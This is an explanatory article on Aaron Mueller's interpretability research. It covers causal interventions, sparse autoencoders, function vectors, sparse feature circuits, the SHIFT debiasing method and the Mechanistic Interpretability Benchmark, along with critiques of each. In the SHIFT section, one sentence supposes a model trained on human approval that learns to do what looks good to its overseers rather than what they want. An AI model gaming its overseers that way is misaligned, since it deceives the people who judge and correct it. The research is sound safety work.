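# Aaron Mueller on sparse feature circuits and benchmarking interpretability methods

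## Who is Aaron Mueller, and what does he count as an explanation of a model?

Aaron Mueller is a computer scientist at Boston University who works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. He studies language models, the networks behind chatbots, which read a text and compute a probability for every word or word-piece that could come next. Training sets a model's billions of numerical weights without anyone writing down the procedure they carry out, so researchers have to work it out afterward. Much of Mueller's research is about how to tell whether a method for finding that procedure has found it.

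Mueller came to interpretability from linguistics. He earned degrees in computer science and linguistics at the University of Kentucky, then a doctorate at Johns Hopkins University under Tal Linzen and Mark Dredze, with a dissertation on how language models handle syntax. Boston University lists a visit to New York University from 2021 to 2023. He then worked with Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel and David Bau of Northeastern University in Boston on a Zuckerman postdoctoral fellowship, and started his own lab at Boston University in autumn 2025.

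In his own statements, Mueller describes the purpose of this work as understanding and control. When recruiting students in October 2024, he wrote that the lab aims to "understand, improve, and precisely control" how language systems learn and use language. A year later, Mueller (2025) posted that causality makes interpretability "more trustworthy and rigorous". In the abstract of a talk for UMass CICS's *Machine Learning and Friends Lunch*, he argues that methods should track how a model's internal states change over the course of a text, and that this will help build "a more predictive and precise science of language model behavior and control".

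*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Mueller led, gives the example of a model that refuses a user's request. The cause might be an internal concept of toxicity or just the mention of a demographic group. The refusal looks the same either way, so you have to look inside the model to tell which it was. The difference matters for safety because a model of the first kind is much more likely to behave safely on requests that nobody has tested.

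### Neurons, heads, features and interventions

A model predicting the next word after "The teacher" should prefer "is" to "are", and after "The teachers" it should prefer "are". Most models get this right, so whether the subject is singular or plural must affect their computation somewhere.

The model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers, a hidden vector, and then revises that vector layer by layer. A single coordinate of the vector is a neuron, in the sense Mueller's papers use, and the value it takes on a given input is its activation. Two kinds of component do the revising. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to what was already there:

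$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden vector after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the MLP's output and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the $j$th attention head. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

Usually no single neuron stands for a concept such as "singular subject". Neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things; the survey's example is a neuron that responds to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers. A common explanation is that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept a direction in the space of activations, which is a weighted mix of many neurons. A direction that stands for one concept is called a feature.

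Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a way to look for features without knowing in advance what they will be. An SAE is a small separate network, and in its basic form it works in two steps:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(h - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d$$

The first step turns a hidden vector $h$ into a much longer list $f$, in which ReLU sets every negative entry to zero. The second step rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$ from the remaining entries. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ so that $\hat h$ is close to $h$ while only a few entries of $f$ are active at once. Each entry is a candidate feature, which a person or another language model labels by looking at the texts on which it is active. The reconstruction is never perfect, and nobody has a list of the model's true features to check the candidates against.

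A feature that is active on singular subjects could still play no part in choosing the verb. To find out, researchers intervene: they replace an activation while the model runs and watch the output. Let $m$ be the probability of "is" minus the probability of "are". Run the model on "The teacher" and record $m$. Run it on the counterfactual input "The teachers" and save the activation of some component $z$. Now run "The teacher" again, but with the saved value $z'$ in place of the natural one. The indirect effect of $z$ is the drop in $m$:

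$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = m(\text{The teacher}) - m(\text{The teacher};\ z := z')$$

In a made-up example, $m$ is 0.40 normally and 0.15 after the swap. The component then has an indirect effect of 0.25 and carries a good part of the influence of grammatical number on the verb. If $m$ did not change, the component made no difference in this experiment.

The choice of replacement value matters as much as the choice of component. Swapping in the value from "The teachers" changes only grammatical number, so it picks out components that respond to that contrast. But it misses others that the task needs, and someone has to write the matched pairs. Ablation, which sets the activation to zero or to its average over many texts, needs no pairs and finds more components, but some of them are the wrong ones. For example, removing a neuron that detects only the word "teacher" may well lower the probability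 of "is", though the neuron has nothing to do with agreement in general. Mueller and colleagues also consider zero a poor default, because a neuron's resting value may not be zero.

### Mechanisms as causal chains

The survey makes these experiments central to its account of explanation. In the philosophy and statistics of causation, a mechanism is a causal chain from a cause to an effect, and Mueller and colleagues adopt that definition for neural networks. A model's complete computation is already a causal graph from input to output, but it is far too large to read. The task is to find a much smaller graph that still accounts for a particular behaviour. Its nodes are mediators, internal units through which the input affects the output, and its edges show which mediators influence which others.

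This definition is stricter than common usage. Researchers often call SAEs a tool of mechanistic interpretability, but an SAE only records regularities in activations. Under the survey's definition, a feature for singular subjects is part of a mechanism only once an intervention has shown that the verb depends on it. In the first version of the survey, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) equated the algorithm they were looking for with a complete causal graph of how a model will generalise. The final version requires only a graph specific to one task, and it includes control of a behaviour as a goal alongside understanding.

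Drawing such a graph requires choosing what its nodes are, and Mueller and colleagues' main complaint in the survey is that researchers often leave this choice unstated. The choice limits what a study can find. If the node is an entire layer, replacing everything in it with its values from "The teachers" gives exactly the same output as typing "The teachers", because all the information passes through the layer. This reveals nothing about how the layer encodes grammatical number. Smaller units can reveal more but have drawbacks. The table summarises the trade-offs that Mueller and colleagues describe, using $\ell$ for the number of layers, $d$ for the length of a hidden vector and $k$ for the number of SAE features per layer.

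| Unit | How readable | Runs of the model needed to search | Prior hypothesis needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer or submodule | Poor: many concepts mixed together | About $\ell$ | No |
| Neuron | Usually poor | About $\ell \cdot d$; up to $2^{\ell d}$ for sets of neurons | No |
| Attention head | Usually poor: each output is a vector with several roles | $\ell$ times the heads per layer | No |
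| Subspace found by alignment search | Depends on the researcher's hypothesis | About $\ell$, plus training | Yes, and matched input pairs |
| SAE feature | Best, once labelled | About $\ell \cdot k$, plus SAE training | No |

Gradients can shorten the searches over layers, neurons and SAE features to a constant number of runs. The method estimates how steeply $m$ changes with each activation and multiplies that slope by the size of the proposed swap. This approximation is linear, so it can be wrong where the network is nonlinear. Training an SAE is a separate step that can take more than a day on one high-end processor, even for a model with under a billion parameters.

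Alignment search is the only entry in the table that requires a hypothesis, such as "the model stores the number of the subject as a separate variable". It learns a rotation of the hidden vector that isolates that variable. Swapping only the isolated part between "The teacher" and "The teachers" should then flip the verb. If the verb doesn't flip, the method does not show what was wrong with the hypothesis. The survey gives an example of a hypothesis that fell short, from a network trained to play the board game Othello. One group of researchers looked for a fixed record of black and white pieces, but a later group found that the network marks pieces as "mine" or "the opponent's", so its record changes with every turn. A successful flip can also mislead, because the rotation is trained and may learn the concept itself instead of finding it in the model.

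The survey names no single best unit. It suggests SAE features for explaining a behaviour without a prior theory, and subspaces for testing a theory. Layers or groups of neurons and heads may be enough for finding a place to edit. SAE features are also the basis of sparse feature circuits, which Mueller worked on too. Heads are harder to study because when one is disabled, others can take over its function. Mueller has written separately on such blind spots in counterfactual experiments.

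In the 2024 version of their survey, Mueller and colleagues wrote that researchers mostly could not tell whether one unit had done better than another, because studies made up their own evaluations and compared their methods only with others that used the same unit. Even faithfulness, the most common measure, had two incompatible meanings. Some researchers used it to mean that a circuit (the part of the network said to carry out a task) reproduces everything the full model does, including its mistakes, while others meant that it contains the parts responsible for good performance. In the final version, Mueller and colleagues still criticize ad hoc evaluation, and they add that a good explanation should use few parts, cover a wide range of inputs, pick out the phenomenon in question and little else, and stay true to the model. They acknowledge that researchers seldom measure breadth or selectivity,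 and that nobody yet has a reliable measure of whether people can understand the result. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, another project Mueller led, covers only faithfulness and sparsity.

Others doubt that causal experiments are as solid a base as the survey suggests. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Their title comes from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and test it against explicit alternatives. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* argues that the indirect effect, measured on single inputs, varies too much to be treated as a fixed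 property of a component, and that methods for finding circuits amplify the variation. In the running example, a head that matters for "The teacher" might matter much less for "The doctor". A large indirect effect on a few prompts is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism, though a mechanism can still be defined as a causal chain.

### Function vectors

A study from Mueller's time at Northeastern applies this approach to attention heads. Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a capable model will continue with "late" without an instruction to produce opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), including Mueller, asked whether some internal state represents the task itself, apart from the particular words.

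They began with correct prompts for a task $t$ and recorded the average output $\bar a^t_{\ell j}$ of every attention head at the last token. Next they scrambled the examples, so that each word had a random partner and the prompt no longer showed what the task was. On these scrambled prompts $\tilde p$ they replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the correct prompts, and measured how much probability returned to the right answer $y$:

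$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^t_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

This is an indirect effect with the subtraction reversed, because the intervention is meant to repair a behaviour rather than break it. Todd and colleagues averaged each head's scores over many prompts and tasks and kept the heads with the highest averages. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they kept 10 of 448 heads. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

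The main test was to add the vector to a hidden vector about a third of the way through the model while the model read a prompt with no examples. Average accuracy over six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation, changed as follows.

| Model | Bare word | Bare word + vector | Scrambled examples | Scrambled examples + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
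| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

Choosing heads by their causal effect worked better than averaging the whole hidden state, which produced a vector that brought GPT-J to only 9.5% accuracy on bare words. The function vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the opposite of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. Results like this partly address the worry about random networks, because the vector produced correct answers in settings that weren't used to construct it.

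The figures count only words that the model already handled correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector brings out. Todd and colleagues report similar results without that filter. In one comparison, success ranged from 83% on the capital cities task to 20% on the past tense task.

The vector seems to work as a trigger. Adding it in the late layers has very little effect, which suggests that later parts of the network have to find the antonym or translation themselves. The vector is also more than a list of likely answers. Todd and colleagues converted function vectors directly into word probabilities and often found words of the right type, such as past-tense verbs for the past-tense task. But when they built a new vector to match the antonym vector's top 100 words, accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8%.

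Some vectors can be combined by arithmetic. For example, adding the vector for copying the last item of a list to the one for naming the capital of the first country, then subtracting the one for copying the first item, should make the model name the capital of the last country. In GPT-J this worked 60% of the time, compared with 32% when the model was given ten worked examples. The same method worked only 6% of the time for translating the last word into French, compared with 45% with examples.

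By the survey's definition, this is one link in a causal chain. Examples in the prompt affect a small set of heads, the heads pass on a vector, and the vector triggers something in the later layers that the study does not explain. Todd and colleagues say that this does not fully explain how models learn from examples. They hope such work will make models easier to audit and control, but warn that the same knowledge could let someone inject functions that cause harmful behaviour.

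*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) tests whether models that process images as well as text, such as Flamingo, also encode tasks as function vectors. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) compares the effect of a function vector with what can be read inside the model using the logit lens. The lens converts a model's intermediate states into word probabilities. In an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma-2, steering with the function vector scored 1.00 at giving a word's first letter, while the logit lens scored 0.08. For reversing the sentiment of a text, the vector scored 0.36 and the lens 1.00. The capitalisation vector scored 1.00 in the same model but 0.06 in the base version of Mistral.

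## How do sparse feature circuits explain and change a model's behaviour?

Attention heads and neurons are usually hard to interpret, so *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2025) builds circuits out of SAE features instead. A person can then read each part of a circuit and remove the parts that should not be there. The method needs trained SAEs and examples of a behaviour, but no prior theory of how the model produces it. Samuel Marks, Can Rager, Eric Michaud, Yonatan Belinkov, David Bau and Mueller released a first version of the paper in March 2024 and presented the final one at the machine-learning conference ICLR in April 2025.

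### From hidden vectors to a circuit

The experiments use Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters and six layers, and Google's larger Gemma-2-2B. Both need many SAEs: one for the output of each attention layer, one for the output of each MLP, and one for the hidden vector after each layer, which researchers call the residual stream. Each SAE rewrites a vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

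Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant offset and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error, the part of $x$ the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the 2024 version, Marks and colleagues put the error at 1–15% of the variance in Pythia's activations. They keep it in the circuit as its own node. The right-hand side then equals $x$ exactly, so the decomposition doesn't change the model's behaviour, and the error nodes contain anything the features miss.

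Every feature and every error, at every token position, is now a candidate node $a$, ranked by its indirect effect on an output measure $m$. In the running example, $a_{\text{clean}}$ is the node's value on "The teacher", $a_{\text{patch}}$ is its value on "The teachers", and $m$ is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect is then the rise in $m$ when the second value replaces the first. Attribution patching, the gradient shortcut mentioned earlier, estimates this for all nodes at once from two forward runs and one backward pass:

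$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{atp}}(a) = \nabla_a m\big|_{a_{\text{clean}}}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Suppose that a feature for singular nouns has activation 3 on "The teacher" and 0 on "The teachers", and that at 3 the slope of $m$ is −0.1. The estimate is −0.1 × (0 − 3) = 0.3. But the slope may be steeper at lower activations. If it averages −0.4 between 0 and 3, the true effect is 1.2, four times the estimate. Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the slope at $N = 10$ points between the two values:

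$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(a) = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) a_{\text{patch}}}\Big)(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching estimated the effects of most nodes accurately but underestimated those in the first MLP and the early residual stream. They therefore used integrated gradients, which requires more backward passes.

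The method averages each node's score over the examples and keeps the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold $T_N$ in absolute value. It similarly estimates a score for each edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$ by multiplying three quantities: how much $u$ changes in the swap, how steeply $d$ responds to $u$ when everything between them is held fixed, and how steeply $m$ responds to $d$. It then uses a second threshold $T_E$ to remove weak edges. When no matched pair of inputs exists, the method uses zero as the replacement value.

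### How much of the behaviour the circuits capture

Marks and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of subject-verb agreement. The easiest is a bare subject ("The parents"). In the harder ones another noun comes between the subject and its verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", or the verb belongs to a relative clause. Their main measure is faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

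$m(M)$ is the full model's score, $m(C)$ is the score when every node outside the circuit $C$ is set to its average, and $m(\emptyset)$ is the score when all nodes are set to their averages. If the full model scores 3.0, the fully averaged model 0.5 and the circuit 1.75, faithfulness is (1.75 − 0.5)/(3.0 − 0.5) = 0.5. A second measure, completeness, applies the same formula to everything except the circuit. It should be close to 0, because a model without the circuit should fail at the task.

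In Pythia-70M, fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while a circuit made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 feature nodes and 50,000 neurons. Removing a few feature nodes destroyed performance, while doing the same with neurons meant removing hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

These figures leave out the first third of the circuit (in Pythia, everything before layer 2), because early nodes tend to respond to particular words and the test sentences use different words from the sentences that produced the circuit. The node counts also include error nodes, each of which is an entire vector and so not comparable to one neuron. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely disrupts the model, and no circuit then gets near full performance. Removing only the attention and MLP error nodes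 does less harm. The faithfulness test checks only nodes, so the evidence for the edges comes from the gradient estimates.

The circuits that people read are smaller and much less faithful. To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues chose an 86-node circuit for Pythia and a 223-node one for Gemma, for sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees". Both have a faithfulness of 0.21, so they account for about a fifth of the behaviour. In these circuits, features at the subject detect whether it is singular or plural. Some promote the matching verb form directly. Others act through features that mark where the relative clause begins and ends, which carry the subject's number past the clause to the verb. Gemma also has features that stay active throughout a noun phrase and track the number of its main noun. In both models, this circuit shares over 85% of its features with the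 one for prepositional phrases ("near the cars"), so the models seem to handle the two constructions in much the same way.

The team also checked whether people could make sense of Pythia's features. On an interpretability scale of 0 to 100, raters gave random neurons an average of 32.6, random features 52.8, and the most influential features for the relative-clause task 62.3. The raters came from an online group of machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a broader sample would probably vary more.

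### A stronger case for neurons

The large gap between features and neurons has not held up well. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace it to two choices in the original comparison.

One difference between the studies is how they define a neuron. An MLP expands the incoming vector into a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. The original study treated the coordinates of the compressed output as neurons. Arora and colleagues used the entries of the longer list, which they think are more natural units because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately. On the same agreement tasks in Llama 3.1 8B, this change alone made neuron circuits about 100 times smaller.

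The other change is the attribution method. Integrated gradients can be noisy in deep models, so Arora and colleagues switched to relevance patching (RelP), which treats each nonlinearity as a fixed linear function during the backward pass and needs one backward pass instead of ten. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching SAE features on MLP outputs. Neurons also leave no unexplained error and need no extra training. Marks and Mueller both gave feedback on a draft of this work.

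Better attribution alone doesn't seem to make neuron circuits as small as feature circuits. *RelP* (2025) repeated the agreement test with relevance patching and obtained more faithful neuron circuits. But in Pythia, doing as much damage as removing a few feature nodes still required removing hundreds of neurons.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied the larger Pythia-1B and found that 18 neurons and a single attention head carry most of the agreement signal. The circuit also worked on other sentence types and on text from Wikipedia. Their number is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because they swapped the circuit's activations between singular and plural sentences, whereas a faithfulness test replaces the activations outside the circuit with their averages.

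They also followed the circuit through training. Pythia-1B learned agreement within the first 2% of its training steps, using a diffuse set of neurons. The circuit then shrank and moved from two attention heads to a third, while accuracy stayed roughly level. So a circuit describes one checkpoint of a model, and a later checkpoint can use a different circuit to produce the same behaviour.

After these results, the argument for SAE features depends more on readability than on sparsity. Their lead in readability is uncertain, because the human ratings covered only the older kind of neuron. However, Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark found no advantage for SAE features over neurons in locating causal variables.

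### SHIFT: editing a classifier by hand

Marks and colleagues used SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), a method for stopping a classifier from relying on the wrong signal, to test whether features that people can read are useful. The usual remedies need labelled examples in which the right and wrong signals point to different labels, and sometimes there are none. For instance, a model trained on human approval may learn to do what looks good to its overseers rather than what they want. If the two always coincide in training, the labels can't be used to tell them apart.

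Mueller and his colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by occupation and gender. Every professor in the training set was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could label every training example correctly using gender alone. Its input was the activations from Pythia's second-to-last layer, averaged over the whole text.

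SHIFT first finds the feature circuit behind the classifier's decisions. A person then inspects each feature and sets the irrelevant ones to zero. They can also retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies, with those features still set to zero. Of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit, the researchers judged 55 irrelevant, including one that responded to female-related words and promoted words such as "husband". They kept others, such as one for nursing terms.

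The table gives accuracy for Pythia on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
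| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neuron reference | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Feature reference | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The concept bottleneck is a competing method whose only input is a text's similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The neuron and feature references had an advantage over SHIFT because they used the balanced labels to choose the 55 units that contributed most to predicting gender. The oracle trained on the balanced set from the start.

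Choosing features by human judgement gave the same overall accuracy as choosing them with labels, and higher accuracy for the worst-performing group. After retraining, the classifier matched the oracle's overall accuracy. The neuron reference did badly because neurons that help predict gender also help predict profession. Neurons may do better than this result suggests, because the reference used the older kind of neuron.

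The deletions also damaged useful information in Gemma. Profession accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%, well short of the concept bottleneck's 90.2%. It reached 95.0% after retraining.

### Did SHIFT need the features?

The biography task was easier than it looked. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 10 of the 55 deleted features came from the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined any words. Deleting only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Deleting only the other 45 gave 84% overall and 58.5% for the worst group.

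A much simpler method also worked. Removing pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies, then training a classifier on layer 1, gave 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% for the worst group. This matches retrained SHIFT without using SAEs. The comparison isn't quite like for like, because the original classifier used layer 4, where word removal reached only 86.5%. The post concludes that the dataset is a poor test and leaves open whether SHIFT is a good method.

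Marks accepted the criticism in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability*, agreeing that word removal is competitive with SHIFT here. He argues that interpretability researchers should show that their methods beat the best alternative with access to the same information. Until someone finds a task where word removal fails and SHIFT succeeds, Marks will worry that SHIFT is just "fancy token deletion". He also concedes that SHIFT would lose to anyone free to collect extra data that separates gender from profession. A follow-up, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, argues that problems that are easy to detect from a model's behaviour are better left to standard machine-learning methods.

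A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out one advantage of SHIFT over word removal. To remove gendered words you must already know that gender is the problem, whereas inspecting a circuit can reveal a false cue that nobody had suspected. The biography experiment is weak evidence for this advantage, because the researchers built the gender bias into it themselves.

SHIFT has become a standard way to grade SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automated it, so that a language model or a classifier trained to detect the false cue can replace the human judge. The score is the accuracy gained from the deletions divided by the accuracy gap between the original classifier and the oracle. The original Pythia result would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a version that uses both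 the biographies and Amazon reviews, and *Aligned Training* (2026) used that version to evaluate a new way of training SAEs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used SAEs specialised for rare concepts to raise accuracy for the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5% without retraining. But if deleting words is enough to solve the biography task, a high score on it may only mean that an SAE has separate features for gendered words.

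### Thousands of circuits, and larger models

In all these experiments, a researcher chose the behaviour to study. Marks and colleagues also tried to automate that choice. They collected passages from a large body of text in which Pythia-70M confidently predicted the right next token, and grouped them by what was happening inside the model. They then computed a feature circuit for each group, which produced thousands of circuits.

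Some of the automatically discovered circuits use two mechanisms for what appears to be one behaviour. One group consisted of passages where the next word was "to". Its circuit had one mechanism for words that "to" can follow directly, as in "asked to", and another for cases with an object in between, as in "direct the user to". Another group continued numbered lists. Its circuit combined general features for counting upward with narrow ones that recognise a specific repeated pattern. Later work re-analysed this circuit. Marks and colleagues describe evaluating these automatically discovered circuits as an open problem, so the circuits are best treated as hypotheses.

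Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning*, adapted the method to Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They studied how models pick up a task from examples in the prompt, the behaviour behind function vectors. Some features detect that a task has been performed earlier in the prompt. These are causally linked, through attention and MLP layers, to features that make the model perform the task. They also found that a sum of a few SAE features closely approximates a task vector, which is similar to a function vector. This helps explain how the examples lead to the vector, which Todd and colleagues had traced only to a set of heads.

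Other researchers have moved from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE reconstructs a vector at one place in the model, while a transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input, also with only a few active features at a time. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a version that spans several layers to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has separate groups of features for Dallas, Texas and "say a capital", which suggests that the model identifies the state before answering "Austin".

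Arora and colleagues reproduced this example with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their method picked out 257 neurons, and they selected 23 with clear descriptions. These fall into six groups that match those of Lindsey and colleagues. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of a different state. Changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions. Changing the group for the general concept of a state did not alter the top answer.

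The links between units are harder to establish than the units themselves. Arora and colleagues tested links directly by removing them, and needed about 100,000 links to reach 80% faithfulness on the agreement tasks, far too many to read. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, another way to learn links between SAE features. It recovered a plausible chain of features for words ending in "-self" across five layers. But it also linked "-self" to a feature for hunger and thirst, which the paper identifies as a spurious correlation.

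## How does the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark compare methods, and what did it find?

In April 2025, Mueller and 22 co-authors released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), a common set of tasks, models and scores to replace the ad hoc evaluations that Mueller's survey had criticised. They presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML that July. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) write in *MIB* that a benchmark is "a claim as to what should be considered important". Theirs is that an interpretability method should pinpoint the parts of a model that cause a behaviour and pass a causal test.

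Mueller and Atticus Geiger, of the research group Pr(AI)²R, are equal first authors. They and Sarah Wiegreffe, of the research institute Ai2, led the benchmark's two tracks, and the paper credits Belinkov with conceiving it.

### Tasks, models and test pairs

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | Mary |
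| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 38 |
| Multiple-choice questions (MCQA) | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four lettered colours | The letter next to "brown" |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | School science questions with four lettered options | A letter |
| RAVEL (second track only) | "Paris is on the continent of" | Europe |

Researchers had already studied IOI and arithmetic heavily. Mueller and colleagues added the two multiple-choice tasks because few had studied them, and less-studied tasks make it easier to notice methods that work only on familiar problems.

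The models are Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion) and GPT-2 Small (117 million). For the circuit track, the team also trained a fifth model, InterpBench, to contain a known circuit for IOI. Explaining how a model does a task makes sense only if the model can do it, so the benchmark uses GPT-2 Small only for IOI, where it scores 92%, compared with 6% on MCQA.

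Each test input comes with fixed counterfactual inputs, because the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, the experiment examines how the model chooses the right name over a random name, rather than how it produces the right name. Researchers develop their methods on public data and upload the results to a leaderboard, which scores them on a private test set. For IOI, the private set uses names and objects absent from the public data. The private MCQA set has only 50 questions, so small differences in scores on it mean little.

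### Two scores for circuits

MIB has a separate score for each of the two meanings of "faithfulness". Both use the faithfulness ratio $f$ from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which is 0 for a fully ablated model and 1 for a circuit that matches the full model:

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit a method picks when allowed to keep a proportion $k$ of the model's edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. It is useful for finding the parts that help the model do the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. It is useful for explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes. Both scores cover many circuit sizes, so the comparison doesn't depend on the researcher's choice of cutoff.

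In an invented example, a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 at sizes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. (The first circuit is tiny, and its size rounds to 0.) Joining the points with straight lines gives

$$\mathrm{CPR} = 0.25 \times (0.4 + 0.75 + 1.0 + 1.05) = 0.80$$

$$\mathrm{CMD} = 0.25 \times (0.6 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.25$$

The value of 1.1 improves CPR but worsens CMD. A circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out parts that push toward the wrong answer, so a high CPR doesn't mean the circuit behaves like the model.

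MIB tests circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. Four-fifths of the area used to compute the scores lies above the 20% size, so the scores depend very little on circuits small enough for a person to read. Random circuits get a CMD of about 0.75, the same score a method would get if its circuits recovered nothing until they contained half the model.

### Which methods find the best circuits?

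The table shows selected CMD scores. A dash means that the method was too expensive to run.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 | ARC Challenge, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
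| Same, integrated gradients over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Same, integrated gradients over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask over edges | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | – | – |
| Neuron attribution, integrated gradients | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Edge attribution with integrated gradients over inputs did best on average on both CMD and CPR. It blends the two inputs, and the network computes its activations for each blend. The version from *Sparse Feature Circuits* blends activations instead, separately for each layer, so it takes longer.

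Exact patching, which the gradient methods approximate, did not always perform best. It was best for IOI in GPT-2 but far behind in Qwen-2.5. On InterpBench, where the score reflects how well a method ranks true edges above false ones, it got 0.28, below the 0.44 of random circuits. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did poorly because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

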